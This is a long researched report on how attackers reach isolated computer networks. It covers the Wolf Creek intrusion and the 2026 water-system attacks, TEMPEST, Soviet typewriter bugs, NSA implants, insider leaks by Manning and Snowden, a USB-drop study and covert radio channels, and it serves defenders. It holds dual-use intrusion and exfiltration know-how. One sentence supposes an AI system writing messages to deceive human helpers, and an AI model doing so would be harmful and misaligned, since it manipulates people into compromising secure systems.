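The claim that the controls were unaffected comes mainly from the operator, and the denial damaged its credibility. No independent inspection has been made public. Security researchers linked the malware, called Dtrack, to the North Korean group Lazarus. The copy they examined contained login details for the plant's internal network, so the attackers had probably explored the administrative side before they built it. That fits espionage against office computers, but it isn't evidence that the attackers tried and failed to reach the reactor controls.

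The evidence about an intrusion at the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas comes from a more independent source, the US Justice Department. In 2022 the department announced charges against three Russian intelligence officers over a hacking campaign against energy companies. It said the hackers broke into the business network of Wolf Creek's operator in 2017, and that the computers on that network were not directly connected to industrial control equipment. Prosecutors had less reason than the operator to protect the company's reputation. However, "not directly connected" would also describe the segment in Operation Highland, so the phrase doesn't establish whether Wolf Creek had an air gap or a well-run firewall.

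Both cases are consistent with separation working, but they are weak evidence of how well it would withstand a determined attacker, because it is not known whether the intruders in either case tried to get through.

### The 2026 attacks on water systems

In 2026 attackers disrupted water systems whose controllers had no isolation. On 7 April seven US agencies, including the FBI and CISA, published a warning titled *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA is the federal agency responsible for protecting civilian networks and infrastructure. Jacobs reports that since at least March the attackers had been connecting over the internet to programmable logic controllers, the kind of device that Stuxnet altered.

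The Iranian attackers used the manufacturer's own engineering software and needed no zero-day. The software let them interfere with a controller's program and change what operators saw on their screens. The victims included government facilities, wastewater systems and energy companies, some of which suffered disruption and financial losses. Federal agencies at first described attacks on controllers made by Rockwell. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they added Siemens, Schneider Electric and other manufacturers when they updated the warning on 22 July.

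The attacks on water utilities increased that summer. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that attackers changed passwords and controllers' network addresses. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some had to run equipment by hand. CISA's figure of over 100 counts the systems targeted, so the number disrupted may be well below 100.

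The agencies attributed the activity described in their April warning to groups affiliated with Iran, but TechRadar describes the attribution of the July attacks as uncertain. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, likewise wrote in August that Iran-linked groups were only suspected. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of a security company, attributes a campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain to CyberAv3ngers, which had interfered with at least 75 industrial devices in 2023. Unit 42 found that the group had moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls.

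A real air gap would have blocked the route used in all of these attacks, but so would a lesser measure. A firewall and a secure gateway would have hidden the controllers from the internet and prevented direct connections to them. CISA urged utilities to make that change as soon as possible. The agencies also advised owners of Rockwell controllers to turn a physical switch on the device to its "run" position, according to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*. In that position the controller does not accept a new program over the network, so an attacker would need somebody on site to turn the switch back.

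The attacks are consistent with the claim that many water utilities use air gaps. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so a hundred exposed ones are very little evidence about the rest. The attacks also do not show what these attackers would have done if they had faced an air gap. The attackers had little reason to try anything harder when thousands of controllers were open to the internet.

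## Declassified and leaked records of implants and stray signals

Attackers can get past a real air gap without using USB drives. Governments have hidden radio transmitters in office machines and picked up the faint signals that electrical equipment gives off by accident. Antivirus software would miss both, so most of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies' declassified histories and leaked documents.

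### Stray signals and the TEMPEST rules

A machine that processes information electrically can send out a weak radio signal, or a pulse along nearby wiring, each time one of its switches opens or closes. TEMPEST is the US codename for the leaking of secrets through such signals. According to the NSA's *TEMPEST*, the signals can travel half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and perhaps a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. The partly declassified article first appeared in an internal journal in 1972 (Schneier, *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, 2009).

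In 1943, a researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories was testing a device that the US Army and Navy used to encrypt teleprinter messages. He happened to notice that an instrument in a distant part of the laboratory spiked whenever the device advanced a step. When he studied the spikes, he found that he could read the message the device was encrypting.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that an enemy could exploit such a small signal and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the street from a Signal Corps code centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text. Bell had supplied the encryption device, so its engineers knew it better than an enemy probably would have, but they needed no access to the code centre.

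Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its cables and masking its signals with others. It built a shielded and filtered version, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat and made maintenance very difficult. Instead, the Signal Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around each communications centre. Taken literally, this would have kept eavesdroppers only 50 feet from the middle of the zone, although the engineers had eavesdropped successfully from about 80 feet.

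After the war the military largely forgot the problem. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered it in the same device and read text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. New rules required code centres to control the area within 200 feet, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their signals would mix, or get a waiver. According to the NSA article, the 200 feet was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that most sites could reasonably control, and nobody had shown that interception was impossible beyond it.

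Evidence that foreign governments used the method is circumstantial. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital building about 100 feet from his code centre. It had disappeared by the next day. In 1964 Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, as well as a large metal grid in the ceiling above the communications area, with a wire leading away from it. These finds are consistent with attempts to eavesdrop on cipher machines, but they don't show that anyone recovered a message.

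Eavesdropping on accidental signals does not require malware on the air-gapped computer, unlike the covert channels that researchers have tested in laboratories. But the eavesdropper can read only what the machine happens to be processing and can't send it commands.

### Soviet bugs in American typewriters

The Soviet Union collected text from typewriters in US diplomatic buildings for about eight years, according to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA. Project GUNMAN, the American operation that found the bugs, began with a warning from an ally in 1983. Maneki doesn't name the country, but Crypto Museum says it was France, which had found a similar device in an embassy teleprinter.

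President Reagan approved GUNMAN in February 1984. The NSA replaced nearly all the electronic equipment at the Moscow embassy, telling most staff that it was an upgrade, and shipped about 11 tons of old equipment and sensitive waste to the United States. A team of about 25 then searched the equipment. On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length.

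Six of the 44 typewriters in that shipment contained bugs. Inspectors then found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16.

A Selectric typewriter prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring each character to the paper. Six metal arms control the ball, and each character needs a different combination of movements. The Soviets installed arms with magnets in their tips and hid sensors in a metal bar inside the machine to detect how the magnets moved. Electronics in the bar turned each keystroke into a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes and sent them to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst.

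Four bits have only 16 possible values, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so several characters probably shared a code. NSA analysts worked out that the Soviets could probably recover the text using the laws of probability. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball did not move for those keys. Encrypting the message afterwards did not protect it, since the bug had already captured it as it was typed.

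The bugs were very hard to find. Their bursts were too short for the inspectors' old equipment to recognise, and the Soviets could switch them off remotely during an inspection. The bugs also transmitted on frequencies close to those of television stations. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy chimney but could not explain it. A technician examined typewriters that year but X-rayed only the motor and parts of the power supply, and the bugs then in use ran on batteries instead. Maneki thinks inspectors would have needed some luck to detect the signals even with newer equipment.

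Soviet intelligence most likely bugged the typewriters while customs officials had them, before they reached the diplomats. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do it in half an hour. The first bugged machine went to Moscow in October 1976 and the last ones in January 1984. Investigators found no sign that an American had helped. They could not determine which secrets the Soviets had obtained, partly because the State Department destroyed its records every two years and nobody could trace who had used which typewriter.

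GUNMAN is stronger evidence than the antenna in Japan because American engineers had the devices and could take them apart. However, a typewriter is much simpler than a computer, and these bugs only sent text out and could not have installed a program or altered a document. The case still shows that a state could keep a radio link running for years inside a guarded building that inspectors had searched.

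### How an intelligence service intercepts a delivery

An intelligence service can tamper with equipment before it arrives without controlling the customs office. The NSA's internal article *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of Hardest Targets* (2010) describes how the agency did this with servers and other network equipment. Staff intercepted a shipment and sent it to a secret location, where they opened the packages and installed an implant. They then repacked everything and sent it on to the buyer. After delivery, the implant contacted the NSA.

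The agency called this interdiction. Der Spiegel, as quoted by MacDailyNews (2013), reported that a service could divert an order for a single computer or accessory in the same way and add malware or hardware. The NSA article calls such operations some of the most productive by Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit, but gives no number. Silicon UK's *NSA 'Intercepted PC Shipments To Install Malware'* mentions 279 operations by the unit in 2010, but that figure appears to cover all the unit's work.

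The article's one example concerns equipment for Syria's state telecommunications company. An implant was silent for several months, then made contact and gave the NSA access to the country's mobile phone network, including records of who had called whom and where they were. This is a documented use of an intercepted delivery, but the equipment was part of an internet backbone, so the implant could reach the NSA over the network's own connections. An implant in an air-gapped computer would also need a radio or some other way out.

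Intellipedia's *Air Gapped Network Threats* (2019), a leaked page from the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki, points out that an attacker who intercepts and alters a product has to plan carefully to get it into the chosen network. A buyer can make this harder by collecting equipment from ordinary stock without revealing where it will go, but a site that always orders specialised equipment from the same supplier is easy to predict.

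The NSA's precautions during GUNMAN show how much work it takes to protect a delivery. Before sending replacement equipment to Moscow, staff X-rayed each item and took it apart to record what it looked like inside. They sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy and closed the outer wrapping with microscopically marked staples. Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door. As far as the NSA could tell, nobody interfered with the shipment, but few private companies could do all this for every new computer.

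### Radio implants in the leaked catalogue

A radio implant creates a connection that doesn't appear in the network's diagrams or cabling, so the owner still believes the network is air-gapped. Attackers need access to the equipment once, to install the implant. After that, they don't have to wait for someone to carry a drive in or out, as long as they have a receiver within range.

In December 2013 Der Spiegel published about 50 pages of an NSA catalogue from 2008 and 2009 that listed implants and other spying tools. The magazine warned that the catalogue was out of date and that the pages it had seen were probably far from complete, according to Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*.

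COTTONMOUTH-I is the device most directly relevant to air gaps. According to the entry reproduced in *COTTONMOUTH-I* (Schneier, 2014), it hides a radio in an ordinary-looking USB plug, such as the one on a keyboard cable. It can load malicious software onto the computer, and its radio link carries commands in and data out. Once somebody plugs it in, it could therefore handle all four of an intruder's tasks. A ban on USB storage would not necessarily stop it, because staff would still need keyboards.

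The entry establishes less than press accounts sometimes suggest. It describes the device in the future tense ("will provide air-gap bridging"), lists its availability as January 2009, and records no installations. The price was $1,015,000 for 50 units, or $20,300 each, which suggests that the NSA intended it for a small number of valuable targets.

The catalogue also offered much cheaper devices, priced as low as $30 according to IEEE Spectrum, that send a signal only in response to a radar beam. This makes them harder to detect by monitoring radio frequencies and lets them run for years on a tiny battery. One version picks up keystrokes from the keyboard's data line, and another fits on a monitor cable and reveals what is on the screen. But an agent has to bring a portable radar unit near the building whenever the agency wants to collect data. Yossi Oren, a security researcher at Columbia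 University, told the magazine that this was "actually spycraft" and unsuitable for mass surveillance.

Some isolated computers already contain a radio, such as a Wi-Fi card. *SOMBERKNAVE* (Schneier, 2014) describes a program for Windows XP that uses an idle Wi-Fi card to contact the NSA through any suitable internet-connected access point nearby. The program does not transmit while the computer's user is using Wi-Fi. In its entry for the program, the NSA calls the target "air-gapped", although a working Wi-Fi card makes that doubtful. The attackers must first get the program onto the computer, perhaps on a USB drive. Removing the card would defeat this method, but switching it off in the settings might not.

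### The eight miles and the 100,000 computers

The New York Times reported in January 2014 that the NSA had used radio implants for years to reach computers not connected to the internet. Two figures from the report became well known, and both are easy to misread.

The implants could send stolen data to hidden relay stations up to eight miles away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show*. A different tool, NIGHTSTAND, had succeeded in attacks from as far as eight miles with external amplifiers and antennas "under ideal environmental conditions", according to its catalogue entry in Schneier (2014), *NIGHTSTAND*. The NSA had already deployed NIGHTSTAND, but it attacks computers on Wi-Fi networks, which have no air gap.

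The Times may have confused the two, or it may have had other documents about relay stations. David Sanger, a Times reporter, told PBS NewsHour that the implants sent their data to a briefcase-sized device called a "nightstand", which makes confusion seem more likely. A tiny transmitter inside a USB plug would normally have a much shorter range than a Wi-Fi attack tool with an amplifier. Without measurements of the implant itself, eight miles is best treated as the upper limit claimed for the whole family of tools.

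The NSA had placed software in nearly 100,000 computers around the world. Computer Weekly's *NSA uses secret radio tech to spy on offline computers* reports that the agency planted most of this software through computer networks. Der Spiegel had reported a projection of about 85,000 infiltrated computers by the end of 2013, by far the majority of them reached over the internet. Neither figure is a count of radio implants or air-gapped computers. None of these reports gives the percentage of computers that were air-gapped, though even 1 per cent of the 100,000 would be 1,000 machines.

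In a statement quoted on PBS NewsHour, the NSA said that publishing "specific techniques and tools used by the NSA" harmed national security. The NSA thus came close to confirming that it used tools of this kind, but not that it used any particular device against an isolated network.

### Whether every crossing used a USB drive

ESET's finding that all 17 known air-gap frameworks used USB drives still holds for the malware it studied. The evidence for one of them, Brutal Kangaroo, is leaked files that the CIA had not confirmed as authentic, according to International Business Times' *The scariest WikiLeaks release yet*.

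The records contradict the broader claim that USB drives are the only way in. The GUNMAN bugs entered with the typewriters and sent their data out by radio. Although typewriters aren't computers, the method would work just as well inside a computer keyboard. The NSA had expected to find a bug in its cipher equipment and had paid too little attention to typewriters.

The wiki page also describes viruses reaching computers on US classified networks in August 2003 and in March and August 2004, apparently through unauthorised connections from the internet. These cases don't show that anybody crossed an air gap, because the viruses were not aimed at classified systems and the connections were hidden ones of the kind inspectors find in factories. They do cast some doubt on Lynn's statement that, before agent.btz in 2008, the Pentagon had not thought its classified networks could be penetrated.

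The page describes people installing hardware on site, both in a military exercise and in crimes. In 2004, US Air Force personnel playing intruders used false credentials to enter the opposing side's headquarters. They installed a device that joined two physically separated networks so they could get in later from the internet. In 2005, cleaning staff at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London attached bugs to keyboards to capture passwords, which criminals then used in an attempt to steal about $300 million. The same year, an Israeli court convicted a man of breaking into a branch of the Postal Bank in Haifa and installing a wireless device, which he had used to access the bank's internal network from a nearby office and steal about $90,000. The page does not specify whether the Postal Bank's network had an air gap, but the theft shows that someone without a state's resources could use a radio implant.

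Intellipedia nevertheless rates complicated attacks as unlikely to succeed, because every additional step can fail. Its example combines an insider, a device that switches on a dormant wireless port, and equipment altered before delivery. It describes a hidden wireless access point as possibly the easiest way into an air-gapped network, and says TEMPEST countermeasures should guard against it. A shielded room blocks both deliberate and accidental radio signals, but it would not stop an implant that waits for a USB drive or uses a cable that leaves the room.

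The most direct claim that a state used a radio implant against an isolated computer network concerns Iran. Sanger told PBS NewsHour that his reporting on the operation behind Stuxnet had made clear that "some device like this had been used back and forth", and that the Times had withheld details in 2012 at the government's request. He described no recovered device, so his claim is weaker evidence than the 16 typewriters. Stuxnet's payload could run without orders, so it didn't need a radio link, but a link could have helped the attackers learn the plant's layout before they built the worm, or find out afterwards whether it had worked.

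## Court cases and experiments on people who carry media

Few attackers can build a radio implant and get it into the right machine. It is usually easier to use someone who already has access to the isolated computer. That person may not know that anything is wrong, may be following a stranger's instructions in good faith, or may be helping on purpose.

### What each kind of helper can do

A deceived helper falls between the unwitting carrier, like the people who used the infected drives at Itami, and the insider, who acts knowingly. The helper does what somebody asks, such as installing a supposed update or lending a colleague a password, but believes a false reason for it.

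| Task | Unwitting carrier | Deceived helper | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting code in | Yes, on an infected drive | Yes, if the request seems routine | Yes |
| Getting it to run | Only through autorun, a software flaw or a disguised file | Yes, by starting the program as asked | Yes |
| Command and control | Only by carrying commands hidden on a drive | Yes, by following instructions until they seem odd | Yes, and can also act without instructions |
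| Exfiltration | Only if malware hides data on a drive that later reaches the attackers | Yes, if the recipient seems entitled to the data | Yes |

An insider who only wants to take documents may not need malware, because people who are allowed to read a file can often copy it.

Helpers who can do more usually expose the attacker to more risk. An unwitting carrier can't betray an attacker they have never heard of. A deceived helper may become suspicious and report the request, and an insider may be able to identify the recruiter. But an attacker, or an AI system writing the messages, can deceive a helper from a distance.

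It can be hard to tell afterwards which kind of helper somebody was, as with the Dutch engineer who reportedly took Stuxnet into Natanz.

### Manning's discs

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, took classified files out of a secure facility in Iraq on compact discs and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. *United States v. Manning*, a 2018 decision by the U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals, sets out the facts.

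Manning already had access to the files. She arrived in Iraq in October 2009, and her job included downloading reports of military incidents and plotting them on maps. Through SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, she could also read State Department cables and assessments of Guantánamo detainees.

Chelsea Manning copied thousands of incident reports to a disc inside the facility, carried it to her living quarters, and transferred the files to her own laptop and a memory card. In January 2010, while on leave in Maryland, she uploaded them to WikiLeaks. Back in Iraq, she used discs again for 700 detainee assessments and for diplomatic cables. She downloaded about 250,000 of the cables.

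That May, Manning told Adrian Lamo, a hacker she was chatting with online, that "the air gap has been penetrated". She described bringing in a rewritable disc labelled as Lady Gaga, erasing the music and writing a compressed file to the disc. She wrote that nobody suspected anything because everyone carried unmarked discs to and from the classified networks. SIPRNet may not have had a strict air gap, but that made no difference to this method because the files left the building on a disc.

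In late March 2010, Manning also brought in Wget, a common program for downloading files in bulk, and put it on her SIPRNet computer without permission. Wget is harmless in itself, but someone with other aims could have installed malware the same way.

Manning could also take requests from outside. She searched government databases for information that WikiLeaks had asked for on its website. In March she asked its leader, Julian Assange, whether the detainee assessments would be valuable, and she downloaded them after he indicated that they would. The air-gap frameworks that ESET studied needed a drive to make a round trip for each such exchange, but Manning could chat online and then go back to work.

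The rules already prohibited what Manning did. She had signed two non-disclosure agreements, and to use SIPRNet she had agreed not to install unauthorised software. She knew the reasons for the rules, since in 2008 she had made a slide show warning against posting sensitive information on the internet. But she could still write discs and run a new program on her computer. The Pentagon's ban on thumb drives was in force when she copied the first reports, yet staff at her base were evidently still using discs.

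Lamo reported Manning to law enforcement on 25 May 2010, about four months after her first upload, and the Army detained her a few days later. A court martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama shortened the sentence in 2017. The forensic evidence and her guilty pleas support the main points of her chats, though she may have been boasting in them.

### Snowden's downloads

Edward Snowden had wider access than Manning because he helped run the networks as a systems administrator, employed by a contractor at the NSA's centre in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began mass downloading on 12 July 2012 and removed more than 1.5 million documents.

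According to the committee, none of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. He used Wget, which was already available to administrators on the NSA's classified networks. He wrote a short program to collect all the internal web pages that were numbered in order. He then used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives.

Even with his access, he could not open some files, so he asked several colleagues for their security credentials. According to the committee, they did not know why he wanted the credentials, which would make them deceived helpers. One of them later lost a security clearance and resigned.

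In 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden was storing far more data than most employees and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. An alarm for unusual storage would have been just as hard to interpret, since administrators often have good reasons to move large numbers of files.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) refers to "various techniques" in its account of how the documents left the network. In May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed time off for epilepsy treatment, and flew to Hong Kong with the documents. He revealed his identity in a newspaper interview in June.

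The government had checked Snowden's background repeatedly. A contractor reviewed it in 2011 and found nothing against him, but never spoke to his former supervisors at the CIA, who had counselled him about his behaviour at least six times. The only character references came from his mother and his girlfriend. In 2012 he took a lie-detector test that was inconclusive, then passed a second one. Better checks would have shown that he was a difficult employee, but many difficult employees never leak anything.

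In June 2012, Snowden installed a software fix on a group of classified servers, apparently to close a security flaw. The servers crashed, and several NSA sites lost access to the network. A saboteur in his position could have caused the same outage on purpose, because administrators have to be able to install software.

The committee's report is hostile to Snowden. Its staff did not interview him or his co-workers and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied the committee's conclusions. In its press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), the House Intelligence Committee calls the 1.5 million figure an estimate. But much of the argument is about Snowden's motives,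 which have little bearing on whether an administrator could remove a huge number of documents.

Manning confided in somebody who reported her, and Snowden came forward himself. Both wanted the documents published, so the government was certain to learn of the loss. An insider who quietly passes files to a foreign intelligence service leaves investigators much less evidence, so the public cases probably underrepresent spies.

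### The attempt to bribe a Tesla employee

In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to put malware on the company's network, which was not air-gapped. Claims Journal's *Russian Man Offered Worker $1M to Sow Malware in Nevada* (2020) describes a plan to keep the security staff busy with a flood of internet traffic during the attack. The malware would copy company data, and the group behind the plan would then demand a ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*.

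Fortune (2020) describes a six-week effort to recruit the employee, a Russian immigrant whom Kriuchkov had met years earlier. Kriuchkov contacted him on WhatsApp on 16 July, flew to San Francisco two weeks later and drove to Nevada, where they spent several days together. The Justice Department said Kriuchkov gave the employee a phone to keep in airplane mode until the money was transferred.

The employee told Tesla and cooperated with the FBI, which recorded some of the meetings. When agents contacted Kriuchkov, he drove overnight to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket out of the country. He later pleaded guilty, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russian man charged with plotting cyberattack on Tesla pleads guilty in US*.

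The group hoped to extort $4 million, so it was prepared to spend a quarter of that on one helper, even though the network was connected to the internet. A helper would be worth more against an isolated computer, because the attackers would have fewer other ways in. The helper would also have to do more, because someone would need to carry the stolen data out.

A single refusal says little about how often such offers fail. If an employee accepts and nobody finds out, there is no court case.

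### The Indian Air Force chief's warning

Governments worry about the same kind of approach. Air Chief Marshal Dixit gave his warning about insiders on 16 November 2026 in answer to a question about "honey traps", in which a spy uses a romantic relationship to obtain secrets. He called these only one aspect of the problem and also mentioned loan sharks and multi-level marketing, according to NDTV's *What Shields India's Military Against Honey Traps*. He presumably meant that people who owe money or want to earn more are easier to recruit. He said that "technical" and "institutional" solutions were in place but did not describe them.

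The Indian Express' *‘Not a honey trap, it’s cyber espionage’* (2026) reports that police accuse an arrested Indian Air Force wing commander of giving a suspected Pakistani operative war-plan documents and military locations, and of trying to install data-stealing malware on a colleague's phone. Investigators told NDTV that a woman had befriended him on social media while he was having personal difficulties. These are allegations, and the malware was meant for a phone, so the case is not evidence that anyone crossed an air gap. However, an officer can reveal a good deal from memory without copying any files.

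Checking staff for debts or suspicious friendships might identify people at risk of recruitment, but it would not find unwitting carriers such as those at Itami.

### The 297 drives at the University of Illinois

The best-known experiment on unwitting carriers tested whether people will plug in a USB drive they find. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues dropped 297 drives around the University of Illinois campus in April 2015, in car parks, corridors, classrooms, common areas and outdoor spaces. Some drives had keys attached or the owner's contact details, some were labelled "confidential" or "final exam solutions", and the rest were plain.

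Each file on the drives was really a web page that included an image stored on the researchers' server. When somebody opened a file on a computer with internet access, the computer fetched the image and the server recorded the request. Nothing ran automatically, so the researchers could not tell whether someone had plugged in a drive without opening a file.

People took 290 of the drives (98 per cent) and opened files on 135 (45 per cent), so the researchers estimated that between 45 and 98 per cent were plugged in. The upper figure is too high because, by the researchers' own count, people returned 36 drives that had never been connected to a computer. Without those, the maximum is about 86 per cent. *Concerns about usb security are real* (Bursztein 2016), a blog post by one of the researchers, gives 48 per cent for drives with opened files, and Hindustan Times repeats that figure, but the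 counts in the paper give 45 per cent.

The first drive was in use less than six minutes after the researchers dropped it. Half of the drives with opened files were in use within 6.9 hours. An attacker would therefore not have waited long, and the university would have had little time to warn people. On the second day people posted about the drives on Facebook and Reddit, and the day after that someone who appeared to be an IT worker advised students not to plug them in. The researchers still judged the attack largely successful.

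Tempting labels made no clear difference. People opened files on 50 per cent of the drives marked "confidential" and 45 per cent of the plain ones, but that gap could easily be due to chance. They opened files on only 29 per cent of the drives with contact details, probably because they could email the owner instead, although that difference could also be due to chance.

Of the 62 people who gave usable survey answers, 68 per cent said they had wanted to return the drive and 18 per cent said they were curious. People tend to give the more flattering reason, and the respondents' choice of files suggests mixed motives. On drives with personal contents, the first file opened was recorded for 31 people, of whom 14 chose the owner's résumé and 13 chose holiday photos.

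### Why a guarded site may be different

Most people on a campus can plug a drive into their own laptop without breaking any rule. At a guarded site, someone would have to pick up a drive, carry it past security and plug it into an isolated computer, or plug it into an outside computer that later infects an approved drive. Staff may also have been warned about this trick. The rate there would probably be much lower than 45 per cent, but the Illinois results cannot show how much lower.

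The share of drives that finders open varies a lot, even in ordinary places. Tischer and colleagues compare their results with two other studies. Finders opened 37 per cent of the drives in an earlier master's thesis, and 17 per cent in a study by the trade association CompTIA, which used 200 drives left in busy public places in four cities.

However, an attacker needs only one drive to reach an isolated computer. If each drive had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, and the chances were independent, 300 drives would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Scattering that many around a military base would almost certainly attract attention, so a careful attacker would have to use far fewer.

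The experiment also could not detect when a drive was opened only on an isolated computer, the event that matters most for an air gap, because a computer without internet access could not fetch the image. Some finders deliberately used an offline computer as a precaution, which the researchers considered reasonable. It is reasonable for somebody with a spare laptop at home, but at a site with an isolated network it could deliver the malware to the network the attacker wanted to reach.

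Five people in the survey said they had risked a computer they cared less about or used university equipment to protect their own. An employee who distrusts a drive might likewise prefer to risk the employer's computer.

Infosecurity Magazine describes a malware infection at a European hospital that began with an employee's own USB drive. He used it to share a presentation with a colleague at a conference in Asia and brought it home infected. The malware then spread through the hospital's computers. A rule against using found drives would not have prevented this, because the drive was his own. The security company Check Point attributed the malware to Mustang Panda, the group behind SnakeDisk. The article doesn't suggest that the hospital had an air gap, but people also carry presentations into isolated networks.

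### Which helpers the usual controls stop

| Control | Unwitting carrier | Deceived helper | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled USB ports and disc drives | Stops the drive | Stops it, unless the helper asks for an exception | Stops ordinary users but not an administrator who can re-enable them |
| Scanning station for incoming media | Stops known malware | Stops known malware if the helper uses the station | Little use, since an insider can avoid it |
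| Logged transfers | Help to trace an infection | Help to trace the request | May deter copying or reveal it |
| Two-person rule | Little use, since both people see a normal transfer | Works if the second person questions the request | Stops someone acting alone |
| Vetting | No use | No use | Screens out some people |

Disabling ports works against the widest range of helpers, but a site that needs to bring in updates must keep at least one port working. The site must also disable network sockets that could be used to connect a device. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, somebody connected a very small computer called a Raspberry Pi to the network without approval, and in April 2018 an intruder used it to get in. Hindustan Times reports that the intruder stayed for about ten months and took about 500 megabytes of data. That network was not air-gapped, and whoever connected the device may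 have meant no harm.

A scanning station can miss malware that its software doesn't recognise. The program that infected the hospital could bypass SmadAV, an antivirus product popular in Southeast Asia. Scanning with several products makes a miss less likely, though a patient attacker can test new malware against all of them first. Scanning for malware also doesn't stop an insider from leaving with documents.

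Logs are useful only if someone reads them and asks questions. The colleague who noticed Snowden's storage did ask, but accepted the answer. A second person who had to approve each copy to removable media might have checked further. Requiring two people only at the door of the machine room would have helped much less, because Snowden collected files over the network.

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA started 40 projects to tighten its security. In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven that dealt with people with special access. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two partially, but had not effectively carried out the other three. One of the partial successes was the two-person rule for data centres and machine rooms. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

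The NSA also meant to reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. It did not know how many there were, because a list it kept by hand had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 it made everyone reapply, compared the result with an earlier guess and declared that the number had fallen. The number rose steadily over the following year. Government Executive (2017) reports that the auditors blamed the lack of an overall strategy.

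NSA officials replied that no single measure could remove the risk and that their layered defences had reduced it significantly. They added that the agency's needs changed daily. That probably explains much of the increase, since staff keep needing files from the other side of the air gap. But each new approval adds another person whom an attacker could trick or recruit.

Facilities outside the NSA had these problems too. Eight years after Manning walked out with her discs, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018) reported failures to lock server racks and to protect and monitor classified data on removable media.

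## Laboratory signals out of and into isolated computers

Disabling USB ports and logging transfers make it harder to carry data out of an isolated network, but they have no effect on data that leaves without a physical device. Researchers have made isolated computers send data to a nearby receiver by radio, sound, heat and light, in most cases without adding any hardware. Far fewer have tried sending commands from outside the building to malware already inside.

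### How an isolated computer can send a signal

The outbound experiments all follow the same model. Malware already running on the isolated computer makes a component work in bursts, or switches it on and off, in a pattern that represents the data. This changes a signal that reaches beyond the case, such as a weak radio wave or a faint noise. A nearby receiver, usually within a few metres, records the changes and decodes them. The data must still reach the attacker, usually over the internet.

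TEMPEST rules deal mainly with signals that machines give off by accident. In a covert channel, malware controls the signal, so it can send a file that nobody has opened for years. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has designed many of these channels. In *Mind The Gap*, Guri (2024) says that breaking into an air-gapped network is feasible but that getting the data out is harder.

The simplest way to encode data is on-off signalling. The sender and receiver agree on how long each bit, a 1 or a 0, will last. The sender produces a signal for that length of time to send a 1 and stays quiet for as long to send a 0.

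Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, used a computer's memory to send data out of an isolated computer by radio. Whenever a computer writes to memory, the current in the wiring between the processor and the memory chips changes quickly, which makes the wiring give off weak radio waves. Guri's program writes to memory continuously to send a 1 and pauses to send a 0.

The receiver also has to detect where each bit begins, so the program starts every block of data with the pattern 10101010, which the receiver looks for. During a long run of zeros, the receiver has no signal to keep time by. For fast transmission, Guri split each bit into two halves and put the signal in the first half for a 1 and in the second half for a 0. The signal then changes in the middle of every bit, which gives the receiver regular timing, but this method needs twice the bandwidth.

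Other channels switch between two frequencies instead of between signal and silence. In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) used a program to vary the load on a processor thousands of times a second, which made the computer's power circuits give off low-frequency radio waves. One rate of variation stood for 1 and another for 0. The program needed no special privileges and also worked inside a virtual machine.

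### What limits the speed

A formula that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948 gives the highest rate at which any code can carry data over a noisy channel with almost no errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

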